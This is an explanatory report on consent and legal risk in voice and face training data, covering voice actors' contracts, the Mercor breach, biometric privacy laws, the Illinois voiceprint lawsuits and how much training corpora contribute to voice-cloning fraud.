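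*Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a California judge rejected Google's attempt to end a suit by David Greene, a former radio host, over a voice in its NotebookLM software. The decision does not settle whose voice it is. In Japan, the anime voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda demanded that TikTok close an account that used an AI clone of his voice. A Tokyo court recognised a right to one's own voice for the first time in the country, according to the Associated Press story in Lazer 99.3's *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that book narrators have also sued over training, and that Google and Meta have asked judges to dismiss those suits.

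### A paid recording with no limits

Lovo's buyers broke their promises, if the actors' account is right. A company with a broad enough contract doesn't need to promise anything.

One of the actors in Sharma and colleagues' study is the original male voice of a large technology company's voice assistant. The actor signed without a lawyer and was paid for a single session, plus a yearly fee for not working for competitors. The contract covered use "in any form or technology now known or unknown, in perpetuity". The company then licensed the voice to others, and it appeared in commercials, explainer videos and a video game. The actor learned of this from a daughter and a friend, and people kept asking about a hotel advert in Berlin. In the interview, the actor describes later renegotiating for higher pay, but the study's table lists the attempt as failed.

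The study follows these problems through the four stages of a voice actor's job: finding work, auditioning, agreeing a contract and delivering files. The interviews lasted about an hour each, and the actors had 4 to 20 years of experience.

The actors see auditions as one of the stages most open to misuse, because they send out samples before they have a contract. Five of them reported hearing their audition recordings in released work. Some treat a request for an unusually long sample as a warning sign. A few put beeps into their samples to make them useless to anyone else, but most think this loses them jobs.

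The people affected by an AI clause in a contract don't always see it. One actor described an audiobook contract that permitted voice replication in an appendix, "Exhibit A", which the publisher signed and the narrator never saw. Another actor had a "No-AI" clause in a video game contract, but the developers never saw it and synthesised the voice. Many actors now attach a standard AI clause from NAVA, a voice actors' association. Another interviewee's agent asked a television client to confirm that it would not use a recording for AI. The client refused to confirm anything, and the interviewee turned the job down.

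Once actors deliver a file, they have almost no way to see what happens to it. One said they only learn of misuse when they "catch it in the wild". Because of this, Sharma and colleagues argue that the usual demands for consent, credit and compensation are too narrow, and they add privacy, reputation and accountability. One actor's game character ended up in AI-generated pornography made by people who had no contract with the actor, so better terms with the game's publisher might not have prevented it.

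Twenty interviews can show how consent fails but not how often. The researchers' list of 16 incidents also covers fewer than 16 separate events. The audiobook appendix, the pornography and an advert that one actor never recorded each appear at least twice, and the two entries on scam calls describe fears rather than events. The actors reported the incidents themselves and may be mistaken about some of them. For example, the actor who reported hearing herself in an advert could have heard someone with a similar voice.

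### Contractors who hand over face, voice and identity documents

Paying people for data should make consent easier to check, since the company knows who they are and has a contract with each of them. But one company may then hold a person's face, voice, name and identity documents together.

The startup Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to a complaint summarised in *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, the law firm that brought the case, Mercor held recorded AI interviews, facial biometric data, background checks, tax and bank details, and screenshots from contractors' own devices.

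In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool that connects software to AI services. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the code collected passwords and other credentials, and that Mercor confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected. Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor. It published samples, including two videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Mercor later acknowledged sensitive personal data had been compromised.

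Headlines turned the claim into four terabytes of voice samples. The complaint gives a different breakdown, which it takes from press reports:

| Material | Size | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate records, such as CVs, contact details and Social Security numbers | About 211 GB | 5% |
| Interview videos and identity checks, including government documents | About 3 TB | 72% |
| Source code and internal systems data | About 939 GB | 23% |

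So more than a quarter of the stolen data contains no voice recordings. Nolan equates a terabyte with roughly 1,000 hours of video, so the largest category would be about 3,000 hours at most. That is still more than enough for an impersonator, who needs only a few seconds of speech. The combination is also worse than anonymous voice clips, because someone who has an interview video, a passport scan and a Social Security number from the same person can imitate that person and also answer a bank's security questions.

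Nobody appears to have publicly traced an impersonation to the breach. Hausfeld mentions only an increased risk. Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* quotes Ben Colman, who predicted that attacks would "undoubtedly happen" within weeks or months, but he runs Reality Defender, a deepfake detection company that sells protection against such attacks. The lack of a known case isn't very reassuring, because the victim of a call made with a cloned voice rarely learns which recording the caller used.

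PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports that Mercor faced at least seven class actions by late April, after the breach, and that plaintiffs allege it used recorded job interviews to train AI models. If so, people who thought they were applying for work were also supplying training data.

### What a consent form should contain

Suppose a company called Northfield Speech offers Halima $2,000 to read aloud for ten hours. Northfield says that it wants to improve software that transcribes speech. A form that gives her real control might read like this:

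1. Parties. This agreement is between Halima and Northfield Speech Ltd. Northfield's representative signs under their own name, and Halima signs for herself.
2. Purpose. Northfield may use the recordings to train and test software that turns speech into text. It needs a new signed agreement for anything else.
3. Cloning. Northfield may not generate speech in Halima's voice or train a speech generator on her recordings. She can permit either one with a separate signature, for a separate fee.
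4. Resale. Northfield may not sell, lend or publish the recordings, or any voice data derived from them. If Northfield is sold or closes, it deletes them first unless Halima agrees otherwise.
5. Term. The permission ends after three years, and Northfield then deletes the recordings.
6. Withdrawal. Halima can withdraw at any time by email. Within 30 days Northfield deletes the recordings and stops using them in new training. It also tells her which finished models have already learned from them.
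7. Storage. Northfield keeps identity documents separate from the recordings, and deletes the documents once it has checked who she is.

The clauses would have helped to different degrees in the cases above.

| What went wrong | Clause that addresses it | What the clause can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr users licensed photos of other people | Parties | Reach hundreds of thousands of strangers after scraping, so their photos would have to stay out |
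| A company translated a podcast in a cloned voice | Cloning | Protect guests who never signed |
| Lovo turned "research" and "test scripts" into products | Parties, purpose and cloning | Stop a buyer who lies |
| A voice assistant's voice spread to other companies | Purpose, resale and term | Help an actor who has already signed it all away |
| An audiobook appendix permitted replication | Parties and cloning | Bind a publisher that leaves the narrator out |
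| Thieves took interviews and identity documents from Mercor | Storage and term | Prevent the break-in itself |

Lovo is the hardest case because its buyers had already made written promises about how the recordings would be used. A form would have required them to give a real company name and answer a direct question about cloning. Sage might then have looked up Lovo and seen what it sold. She and Lehrman say they didn't know what speech synthesis was at the time, so they could learn very little from a general promise about "research".

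The withdrawal clause is deliberately limited because deleting a recording doesn't change a model that has already learned from it, and promising otherwise would mislead Halima. The resale clause may not hold up in a bankruptcy like Lovo's, which is a good reason to include the term and storage clauses as well. The cloning clause doesn't protect people who never signed anything, such as Dennis.

Anyone who uses the recordings also needs to know what the speakers agreed to. The "No-AI" clause in the video game contract failed because the developers never saw it. A dataset should therefore list, for every recording, which form the speaker signed, when they signed it and which uses it allows.

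If a dataset maker says that everyone consented, the checker should ask to see a blank consent form and the signed forms for a random sample of speakers. The checker, not the maker, should draw the sample. If 6 percent of the speakers never signed, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). Fifty valid forms are therefore good evidence that fewer than 6 percent are missing, though not that every speaker signed.

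## Check which laws apply to a face or voice in a corpus

A missing consent form matters legally only if a law required consent. Whether one did depends on where the person lives and what the developer's software did with the recording. A checker can start by asking whether the item legally counts as biometric data. If it does, an exception for public material may still cover it. If no exception applies, a law may ban the collection outright. Several of the laws below changed between 2024 and 2026, so the current text of a statute is safer to rely on than a summary.

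### Is it biometric data at all?

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, or BIPA, requires a company to get written consent before it collects a biometric identifier, and lets individuals sue. The identifiers are fingerprints, voiceprints, retina or iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. The definition excludes photographs and doesn't mention ordinary sound recordings, so neither Ruth's wedding photo nor an episode of Halima's podcast is a biometric identifier by itself.

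Data that software computes from a file may be covered even when the file itself is exempt. In an early case over Google Photos, Google argued that a face scan made from an exempt photo must also be exempt. A federal judge in Chicago rejected this argument in 2017, and most judges since have agreed with that ruling. A checker therefore has to know what happened to each file after it was collected.

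| Step | What the software computes | Is it a BIPA identifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Storing photos or audio | Nothing | No |
| Marking where faces are, as CommonPool's makers did | A box around each face | Probably not, since a box identifies nobody |
| Separating the speakers in a podcast | Usually an embedding for each stretch of speech | Arguably |
| Confirming a celebrity with face recognition, as VoxCeleb's makers did | A face embedding, compared with a known face | Very likely |
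| Training a voice generator that uses speaker embeddings | An embedding for each recording | Disputed in court |
| Training a voice generator directly on clips | No separate embedding | Harder to argue |

The third row is easy to overlook. Someone who cleans up audio but never trains a voice model may still have computed something very like a voiceprint of every speaker.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats any photo or recording of an identifiable person as personal data, so a developer needs a legal basis to use it. Stricter rules, which usually require explicit consent, apply to biometric data processed to identify a person uniquely. According to the regulation's preamble, photographs don't automatically fall under those rules. A developer who trains an image generator on someone's photo without running face recognition can argue that they don't apply, but a company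 that builds a face search engine can't. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening parts of the GDPR for AI training, so a checker should look up the proposal's current status.

### Two rulings on Meta

Whether the GDPR's stricter rules apply depends on the purpose of the processing. Under BIPA, it is harder to tell whether a company collects a voiceprint if its software could identify a speaker but never does.

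Natalie Delgado, an Illinois citizen, sued Meta in a California federal court in 2023, alleging that it took her voiceprint without complying with Illinois's biometric privacy law (BIPA). Dinzeo (2026) reports in *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio* that the judge denied Meta's request to end the case before trial in June 2026, finding a factual dispute over whether Meta's voice-processing systems, together with its account data, could identify users by their voices. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg concludes in *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* that companies face a real risk when they process voices in a way that could identify people, even if they never identify anyone.

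The mention of account data matters to anyone who keeps a corpus, because an embedding stored next to a channel name or a video's address can lead straight to a person. An embedding with no name attached identifies nobody unless there is something to compare it with. By that reasoning, VoxCeleb carries more legal risk than the same clips would without their speakers' names, although the names also let those speakers find out that they are in it.

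In September 2026 Meta won a similar-sounding case, in which a California user accused it of capturing voiceprints through its messaging services. According to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*, the judge found that the user had permitted this use of his data by opening an account. He had sued under an anti-hacking law, as MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026) reports, and permission is a strong defense to such a claim.

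The two results are compatible because BIPA requires much more than general permission. Before collecting a voiceprint, a company must tell the person in writing that it is collecting it, why, and for how long, and must then receive a written release. Since August 2024 an electronic signature has been enough for the release, so a click on an account form could count if the form included those disclosures. Few general terms include them, and even those that do wouldn't cover Halima's podcast guests.

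### Does it matter that the material was public?

Developers often defend scraping by pointing out that anyone could see or hear the material. How far that helps depends on the law.

| Law | Treatment of public material | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois (BIPA) | No exception | The person affected |
| EU (GDPR) | The stricter biometric rules don't cover data that the person has clearly made public | Regulators and the person affected |
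| California | Exempt, except for biometric information that a business collected without the person's knowledge | State officials |
| Oregon | Exempt if it comes from widely distributed media, or if the person seems to have lawfully made it public | The attorney general |
| Texas | An online photo or clip doesn't prove consent, unless the person posted it | The attorney general |

Under the GDPR and Texas law, it matters who posted the material. Halima published her own podcast, and a developer can use that against her. But neither law treats the photographer's decision to publish the wedding photo as Ruth's.

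California's and Oregon's laws are worded similarly but cover different data. California's definition of biometric information includes face images and voice recordings from which software can extract a template, if the business uses or intends to use them to establish identity. Oregon leaves out photos, recordings and any data generated from them, unless someone generated or used the data to identify a particular person. Embeddings that a speech developer computes only to make its model sound better would therefore probably fall outside Oregon's definition. California's law also applies only to larger businesses, and mostly gives people rights to object or ask for deletion afterwards.

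Texas tightened one part of its biometric law and loosened another on 1 January 2026. The legislature made clear that a company can't infer consent just because a photo or clip is online, unless the person in it made it public. It also exempted the use of biometric identifiers to develop and train AI systems, as long as nobody uses the system to identify a specific individual. An image generator trained on Ruth's photo would normally come under this exemption, so the stricter consent rule wouldn't protect her. If the developer later uses the same identifiers for a commercial purpose outside the exemption, the ordinary duties and penalties apply again.

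The exemption matters because Texas has collected far more than any other state. According to Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion under this law, which, like BIPA, names voiceprints. Loevy & Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026) puts Google's payment at $1.375 billion, over voiceprints and face geometry captured through Google Photos and Google Assistant. Both settlements came before the change.

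Hong and colleagues argue that lawmakers should rethink what "publicly available" means so that it meaningfully limits AI built from indiscriminate scraping. Ruth's case supports their argument. Exceptions for public material rest on the assumption that someone chose to publish it, but often that was not the person in the picture.

### Is the collection itself banned?

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or security cameras. The ban still applies when consent forms or licences cover part of the collection. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

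The European Commission's guidelines, which don't bind courts, exclude voice samples from the EU's ban on untargeted face scraping, so scraping podcasts doesn't break this rule. They also exclude collections used only to train or test models without identifying anyone, so the ban probably doesn't cover a LAION-style image set. "Untargeted" means gathering whatever faces turn up. MegaFace's photos of Flickr strangers fit that description much better than MS-Celeb-1M, whose makers searched for a list of names. Anyone checking a face corpus should therefore ask whether it can be used to look up a person.

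The clearest example of what the ban covers is Clearview AI, a US company that has collected tens of billions of face photos from the web and sells police a tool for searching them. European regulators acted against the company under the GDPR before the ban existed. In 2021, France's regulator ordered Clearview to stop collecting photos of people in France and to delete the ones it had. It fined the company €20 million in 2022 and another €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had complied. Italy and Greece each fined the company €20 million, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

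These regulators' actions seem to have had little effect. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes their authority over it. By late 2025, none of them had publicly reported collecting a fine or confirming a deletion. In Britain, a tribunal overturned a £7.5 million fine against Clearview in 2023 because the regulator lacked jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025.

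Lawsuits in Illinois got further because courts there could enforce rulings against Clearview. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview agreed to stop offering its face database to most private companies in the US and, for five years, to state and local police in Illinois. A separate class settlement, which a federal judge approved in March 2025, gave the people in the database a 23 percent stake in the company, then worth about $52 million.

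### The nine Chicago suits

Over three days starting on 11 May 2026, a group of Illinois voice professionals filed nine proposed class actions in Chicago's federal court against Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. Meisel (2026), in *Tech giants sued over 'stealing' voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*, calls the suits a new frontier for Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which until then had mostly produced cases about employees' fingerprints in timeclocks.

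The seven plaintiffs are the broadcasters Carol Marin and Philip Rogers, the podcasters Robin Amer, Yohance Lacour and Alison Flowers, and the audiobook narrators Lindsey Dorcus and Victoria Nassif. Flowers is not in the Amazon and Apple cases, according to *Illinois Journalists, Actors, and Vocal Artists File Class-Action Lawsuits*, a statement by the plaintiffs' law firm, Loevy + Loevy. The plaintiffs are suing over published recordings that the companies allegedly took from other platforms, and no account terms connect them to that use. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit* (2026) is therefore misleading when it describes the dispute as one over users' data.

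Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026), against a company that sells synthetic speech and voice cloning, sets out the legal theory in the most detail. Its first five counts match the five duties in section 15 of BIPA.

| Section 15 | Duty | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Publish a schedule for keeping and destroying biometric data | The company's policy covers only its own customers |
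| (b) | Give written notice and get a written release | Nobody asked the speakers |
| (c) | Don't sell or otherwise profit from biometric data | Every product depends on their voiceprints |
| (d) | Don't pass biometric data on without consent or another exception | Vendors and business customers receive models that contain it |
| (e) | Protect it with reasonable care, and at least as well as other confidential data | Business customers can have their audio deleted after processing, but speakers in the corpus can't |

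Duty (c) has no exception for consent. Some judges have limited the duty to products that incorporate the biometric data itself, which is probably why the plaintiffs insist in their complaint that the voiceprint "is the product". The plaintiffs also sue under Illinois laws on publicity rights, consumer fraud and deceptive trade practices, and for unjust enrichment. They want damages and a court order to destroy or retrain the models.

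The professionals who sued propose a class that covers people whose recordings were made in Illinois, including interviewees, panel guests and callers. They estimate that it has hundreds of thousands of members or more. If Halima records in Chicago, she and her guests could belong to it.

#### Whether anyone used the recordings

The main defence so far is that the plaintiffs haven't shown that any company used their voices. Apple's lawyers wrote that the plaintiffs "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet", according to The American Bazaar. Google and Meta asked for dismissal in late July.

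In their complaint against ElevenLabs, the plaintiffs concede that they have no direct proof the company trained on their recordings, but they give six reasons to infer that it did. They say that models as good as the company's need a lot of clean, single-speaker audio, that their recordings fit that description, and that the recordings have been public on major platforms for years. They also allege that the company has gathered such audio before, has never said where its voice data came from, and could have seen from the platforms' pages that these recordings came from Illinois.

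These reasons make it likely that ElevenLabs trained on recordings like the plaintiffs', but they do little to show that it used Marin's broadcasts in particular. The point about past conduct rests largely on *Vacker v. Eleven Labs*, a 2024 suit in which two voice actors said the company had built its voices "Bella" and "Adam" from their audiobooks. The parties settled confidentially in August 2025, so no court decided whether the claim was true. The company's silence is suggestive, since it did announce that its music model was trained on licensed data, but companies keep quiet about training data for many reasons.

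The plaintiffs reply that only the company has the records needed to settle the matter, and judges sometimes let a case proceed on inference for that reason. But their complaint is somewhat inconsistent about what those records contain. The lawyers state that ElevenLabs has logs with identifiers for speakers and files when they argue that a class action is manageable, but they allege that it keeps no record of which voiceprints came from whom when they argue that it protects voices badly. Both claims could be partly true if the company logs its files but not the people in them.

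They also propose to identify class members by comparing the models' output with public recordings. That would be weak evidence, since a clone of Dennis would also match his public recordings, although he is in no corpus. The files themselves would be better evidence, and a checker with access to a corpus can search it for them.

A recent appeal may help the defendants. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*, the Seventh Circuit, whose rulings bind the Chicago judges, agreed with the lower court in August 2026 that phone and tablet users had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data. That case concerned a company's own customers, not scraped recordings, but it shows that the court won't assume a company has the data.

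#### Whether a model contains voiceprints

Even if the plaintiffs prove that their recordings were used, the two sides would still disagree about what a voiceprint is. The plaintiffs argue that training always extracts the features that distinguish one speaker from another, and that BIPA covers those features whether they are stored as separate embeddings or spread through the model's weights. The companies' own wording gives this argument some support. ElevenLabs tells customers that its technology analyses their speech to "formulate a distinct voice model", and Loevy & Loevy's *Rogers v Amazon Complaint* (2026) cites Amazon's use of the word "voiceprint" in its product documentation.

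Those phrases describe customers who upload a voice to have it cloned, and tools made to recognise speakers. They make it less clear what training does with one voice among hundreds of thousands. A model that learns mostly how voices vary may hold very little that could identify Marin. Meisel reports that experts think the cases could depend on whether the voiceprints are identifiable. The June ruling against Meta helps the plaintiffs on that point.

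#### Where the cases stand

The nine suits went to seven different judges, and Apple has asked for one judge to hear them all. Yelovets, in *When a voice becomes data*, described the allegations as still unproven on 20 October 2026, and no judge appears to have ruled on the requests for dismissal by early December. Yelovets writes that courts will also have to decide, among other things, whether the defendant controlled the data and where the conduct took place. The location could decide a case by itself, since an Illinois law has limited reach over a company that processed the recordings elsewhere.

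Musicians are also suing under BIPA. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026) mentions three earlier suits by independent musicians against Google and the AI music generators Suno and Uncharted Labs. Matthew Kugler, a law professor quoted in ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*, thinks BIPA claims could let musicians avoid the fair use defence, which applies to copyright.

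Another suit against Suno, in Boston, combines BIPA with publicity laws from 14 states and Puerto Rico. The musicians argue that a record label's licence doesn't include rights to an artist's identity. Creative Commons labels raise the same problem, though here the licence is paid. Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, reports that the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss on 25 November, one day after 16 more plaintiffs joined. She denied it because of the new complaint, so the denial probably wasn't a judgment on the strength of the claims, and Suno can presumably file again.

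### What a BIPA violation could cost

BIPA sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is higher. The total therefore depends mostly on what counts as one violation.

In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court decided in *Cothron v. White Castle*, a case about employees' fingerprints, that every scan was a separate violation. The legislature overturned that rule on 2 August 2024. Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* explains that a company now commits a single violation when it repeatedly obtains the same identifier from the same person by the same method. On 1 April 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific*, a federal appeals court applied the new rule to cases already pending when it passed. State courts don't have to follow that ruling.

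Suppose a company trains a speech model on podcasts with 54,000 American speakers and 20 clips of each. Illinois has about 3.7 percent of the US population, so if the speakers are distributed like the population, about 2,000 of them live there, and they account for about 40,000 clips. Suppose also that a court finds the company computed a voiceprint from every clip.

| Way of counting | Negligent | Intentional or reckless |
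|---|---|---|
| Every clip (the rule before August 2024) | $40 million | $200 million |
| Once per person | $2 million | $10 million |
| Once per person for each of the five duties | $10 million | $50 million |

According to Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision*, the new rule allows one recovery per person, which gives the middle row. The plaintiffs in the ElevenLabs case cite the same decision to support the bottom row. Until a court settles this, a careful estimate should show both figures.

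The number of people affected is now the most important input for estimating damages, and company records can be misleading. Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026) reports that more than 13 million Apple IDs had an Illinois billing address and a device that could run Siri, yet Illinois has fewer than 13 million residents. Amazon's figure is better because it counts people with voiceprints. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire Episode 128* (2025) reports that Amazon admitted to about 1.18 million such Alexa users. At one recovery of $1,000 to $5,000 each, damages would total between $1.18 billion and $5.9 billion.

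These are upper limits for each way of counting, because judges may award less and most cases settle. In 2023, in the first BIPA settlement over voiceprints, Whole Foods paid 330 warehouse workers $300,000, or about $900 each before legal fees. Those workers knew who had recorded them, but a podcast guest would first have to prove that the company had the recording.

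## Judge what training data adds to voice cloning fraud

A court can make a company pay for taking a voiceprint even if nobody ever imitates the speaker. Whether the taking also helps criminals depends on what a cloning model gets from its training corpus and what it gets from the reference sample.

### How a model learns to continue any voice

*Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) describes a speech model from Meta that learns by filling gaps in recordings. The training software hides part of each recording, usually at least 70 percent, and the model has to fill the gap using the remaining audio and the full transcript. The model gets no label identifying the speaker. The transcript provides the missing words, but the voice, mood and background noise can only come from the remaining audio, so the model has to learn to carry them over.

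Voicebox works on a spectrogram, which here has 100 frames per second and 80 numbers per frame for the energy at different pitches. To fill a gap, it starts from random noise and moves it step by step towards speech. Training teaches it which way to move, a method called flow matching. Leaving out one tiny constant, the objective is:

loss = average of | m ⊙ (u − v(xₜ, c, z, t)) |²

- x is the spectrogram of the real recording, and x₀ is random noise of the same size.
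- t is a random number between 0 and 1, and xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x mixes the two. At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recording.
- u = x − x₀ is the direction from the noise to the recording, which is the right answer.
- v is the model's prediction of that direction. Its inputs are the mixture, the value of t, the audible part of the recording (c) and the speech sounds of the transcript, lined up with the frames (z).
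- m is 1 in hidden frames and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so only errors inside the gap count.
- The bars and the square add up the squared errors. The average runs over many recordings, gaps, noise samples and values of t.

Suppose one entry in a hidden frame is 0.8 and the noise there is −0.4. At t = 0.25 the mixture is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1, and the right direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If the model predicts 1.0, this entry adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the loss.

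Cloning is the same task with different inputs. The software treats Dennis's birthday clip and the sentence the fraudster wants as one recording with the second part hidden, and the model fills in the hidden part using the voice from the first.

VALL-E, the Microsoft model mentioned earlier, reaches the same result by a different method. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how a neural codec first turns speech into 75 frames a second, with eight codes in each. One model then predicts the first code of each frame from the text and the codes before it, much as a language model predicts the next word, and a second model fills in the other seven. The reference sample is the beginning of the sequence that the first model continues. When Wang and colleagues withheld the sample from that model, similarity to the target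 speaker fell from 0.585 to 0.236, even though the second model still received it, so most of the likeness comes from the sample.

### Whether the target has to be in the corpus

The similarity scores in this section are cosine similarities, and they can only be compared within one experiment. For scale, two real recordings of the same person scored 0.754 on average in a test by Le and colleagues, and speech that Voicebox generated from a three-second clip scored 0.662.

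Wang and colleagues tested VALL-E only on speakers who were absent from its training data. Listeners rated how closely each clone matched the speaker on a scale from 1 to 5, and the clones averaged 4.38 against 4.5 for real speech. In a second test, a competing model, YourTTS, had the advantage of having trained on 97 of the 108 test speakers. VALL-E had trained on none of them but scored slightly higher, 0.382 against 0.357. The models differ in design, and VALL-E had trained on roughly a hundred times as much speech, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having a speaker in the training data. It does suggest that training on a lot of other people's speech can help more than training on a little of the target's.

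Kim and colleagues come closest to isolating how much a person's recordings in the training data improve a clone of their voice. They trained Voicebox on about 50,000 hours of audiobooks, then trained it again from scratch without ten of the speakers, who had about 20 minutes of audio each. The first model cloned those ten people with a similarity of 0.708, and the second with a similarity of 0.687.

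That gap of 0.021 is small, and part of it may be unrelated to the ten speakers, because the second model also scored a little lower on people who were in neither corpus (0.643 against 0.649). In the same research, recordings of two different people typically scored about 0.17, so even the full gap is only about 4 percent of the distance between a stranger's voice and a good clone. The experiment's main weakness is its scale. It used ten speakers with 20 minutes of audio each, which gives little evidence about someone like Halima, who may have hundreds of hours of podcasts in a corpus.

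Fine-tuning a model on recordings of the target can make the cloned voice more similar. *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (2026) reports similarities of 0.425 and 0.454 for three speakers who were not in the models' training data, and 0.554 after fine-tuning on the speakers' own recordings. A fraudster who fine-tunes a model needs more than a three-second clip of the victim, but the victim still doesn't have to be in the original training data.

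### What the corpus does supply

Any one person's recordings may matter little, but developers still want large numbers of recordings. Several experiments have varied the size of the corpus while keeping the model the same. *WavTTS* (2026) compares training on the audiobook readings in LibriTTS with training on the web recordings in *Emilia*. Emilia's developers trained a Voicebox-type model on growing amounts of speech. *MegaTTS 3* (2025) uses the most speech, up to 600,000 hours in English and Chinese, including audiobook recordings mostly from YouTube and podcast sites.

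| Experiment | Hours of training speech | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| *WavTTS*, larger version | 585 | 0.31 |
| | About 100,000 | 0.65 |
| *Emilia*, Voicebox-type model | 5,000 | 0.418 |
| | 134,000 | 0.606 |
| *MegaTTS 3* | 2,000 | 0.52 |
| | 40,000 | 0.63 |
| | 200,000 | 0.65 |
| | 600,000 | 0.66 |

The WavTTS result is the most revealing, because the small corpus was enough for clear speech. Speech recognition software got about 2 percent of the words wrong with either corpus. What the model lacked after 585 hours was the ability to sound like the person in the clip. (The two corpora also differ in kind, so size may not explain the whole difference.)

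The gains then shrink quickly. Emilia's makers found that improvement levelled off at around 100,000 hours, and in the MegaTTS 3 test, tripling the corpus from 200,000 to 600,000 hours raised similarity by only 0.01. Enlarging the model from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, with the corpus fixed at 600,000 hours, helped more, raising similarity from 0.66 to 0.74. Developers are still collecting data, and *CosyVoice 3* (2025) reports a corpus of one million hours.

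The number of speakers matters as well as the number of hours. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Text-to-Speech Model with Purely Synthetic Data*, kept the amount of speech constant and varied the number of speakers up to 1,000. Intelligibility stopped improving much after about 50 speakers, but similarity kept rising until about 500. Their model was tiny, so the turning point for a large one is probably much higher. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (2018) also found that clones improved as the speaker encoder learned from more people. It noted that this training needs no transcripts and tolerates poor audio, which makes ordinary web recordings useful.

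Current corpora are far larger. *Chatterbox-Flash* (2026) lists 528,000 speakers in about 70,000 hours of public and privately collected speech, an average of eight minutes per speaker.

#### What kind of speech, and in which language

Training sets of the same size can give different results. *Raon-OpenTTS* (2026) compares two sets of 47,000 hours and reports a similarity of 0.558 after training on Emilia's English recordings and 0.605 after training on a selection from its own pool. *Emilia* compares its own English recordings, which were scraped from the web, with a similar amount of audiobook speech. With a Voicebox-type model, the audiobooks were better for cloning people who were reading aloud (0.625 against 0.585), and the web recordings were better for spontaneous speech (0.601 against 0.528). A fraudulent phone call is meant to sound spontaneous, so the web recordings help with the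 kind of speech a fraudster needs.

Language sets another limit. Given an English clip, the same type of model scored 0.588 when it produced English but 0.386 when it produced Chinese, although its corpus covered both languages. Someone who knows Dennis would probably also find a clone of him less convincing in a language he doesn't speak.

Extending voice cloning to a new language takes surprisingly little speech if a model already exists. *BanglaBox* (Ahmed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned an open model, already trained on English, on Bangla speech. With 100, 200 and 520 hours of Bangla, the cloned voices scored 0.54, 0.59 and 0.627 for similarity to speakers outside the training set. The whole Bangla corpus has 36 speakers, 13 of whom signed consent forms for studio recordings, while the rest come from public datasets. Their speech was enough to make strangers easier to clone in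 a language with over 230 million speakers, but only because the English model had already learned from a much larger group.

Training on another model's output can also hide where a model's ability came from. The Turkish model *Alania-2* trained on 18,195 hours of speech, 90 percent of it generated by a larger speech model and the rest from YouTube. Searching the synthetic part for real people would turn up few or none, even though the larger model had learned from recordings of real people.

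### Where fraudsters get the clip

The fraudster needs much less audio than the developer. Turetzky and Adi (2026), in *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?*, cloned speakers from YouTube recordings with several open models. With one of them, Qwen3-TTS, similarity averaged 0.556 from three seconds of audio and 0.650 from ten. A developer might need tens of thousands of hours of other people's speech to match the gain from those seven extra seconds of the target's voice. This comparison is rough because the encoders differ.

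Publicly posted video and audio are the best-documented source of voices for cloning. The US Federal Trade Commission warned in March 2023 that a caller can imitate a relative using a short clip from content posted online. McAfee surveyed about 7,000 adults in seven countries that year, and 53 percent said they shared their voice online or in recorded messages at least once a week. McAfee sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure, but this one is plausible. McAfee's more widely quoted result, that one in four respondents had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had, is much weaker, because people who receive such calls usually can't tell whether the voice was cloned.

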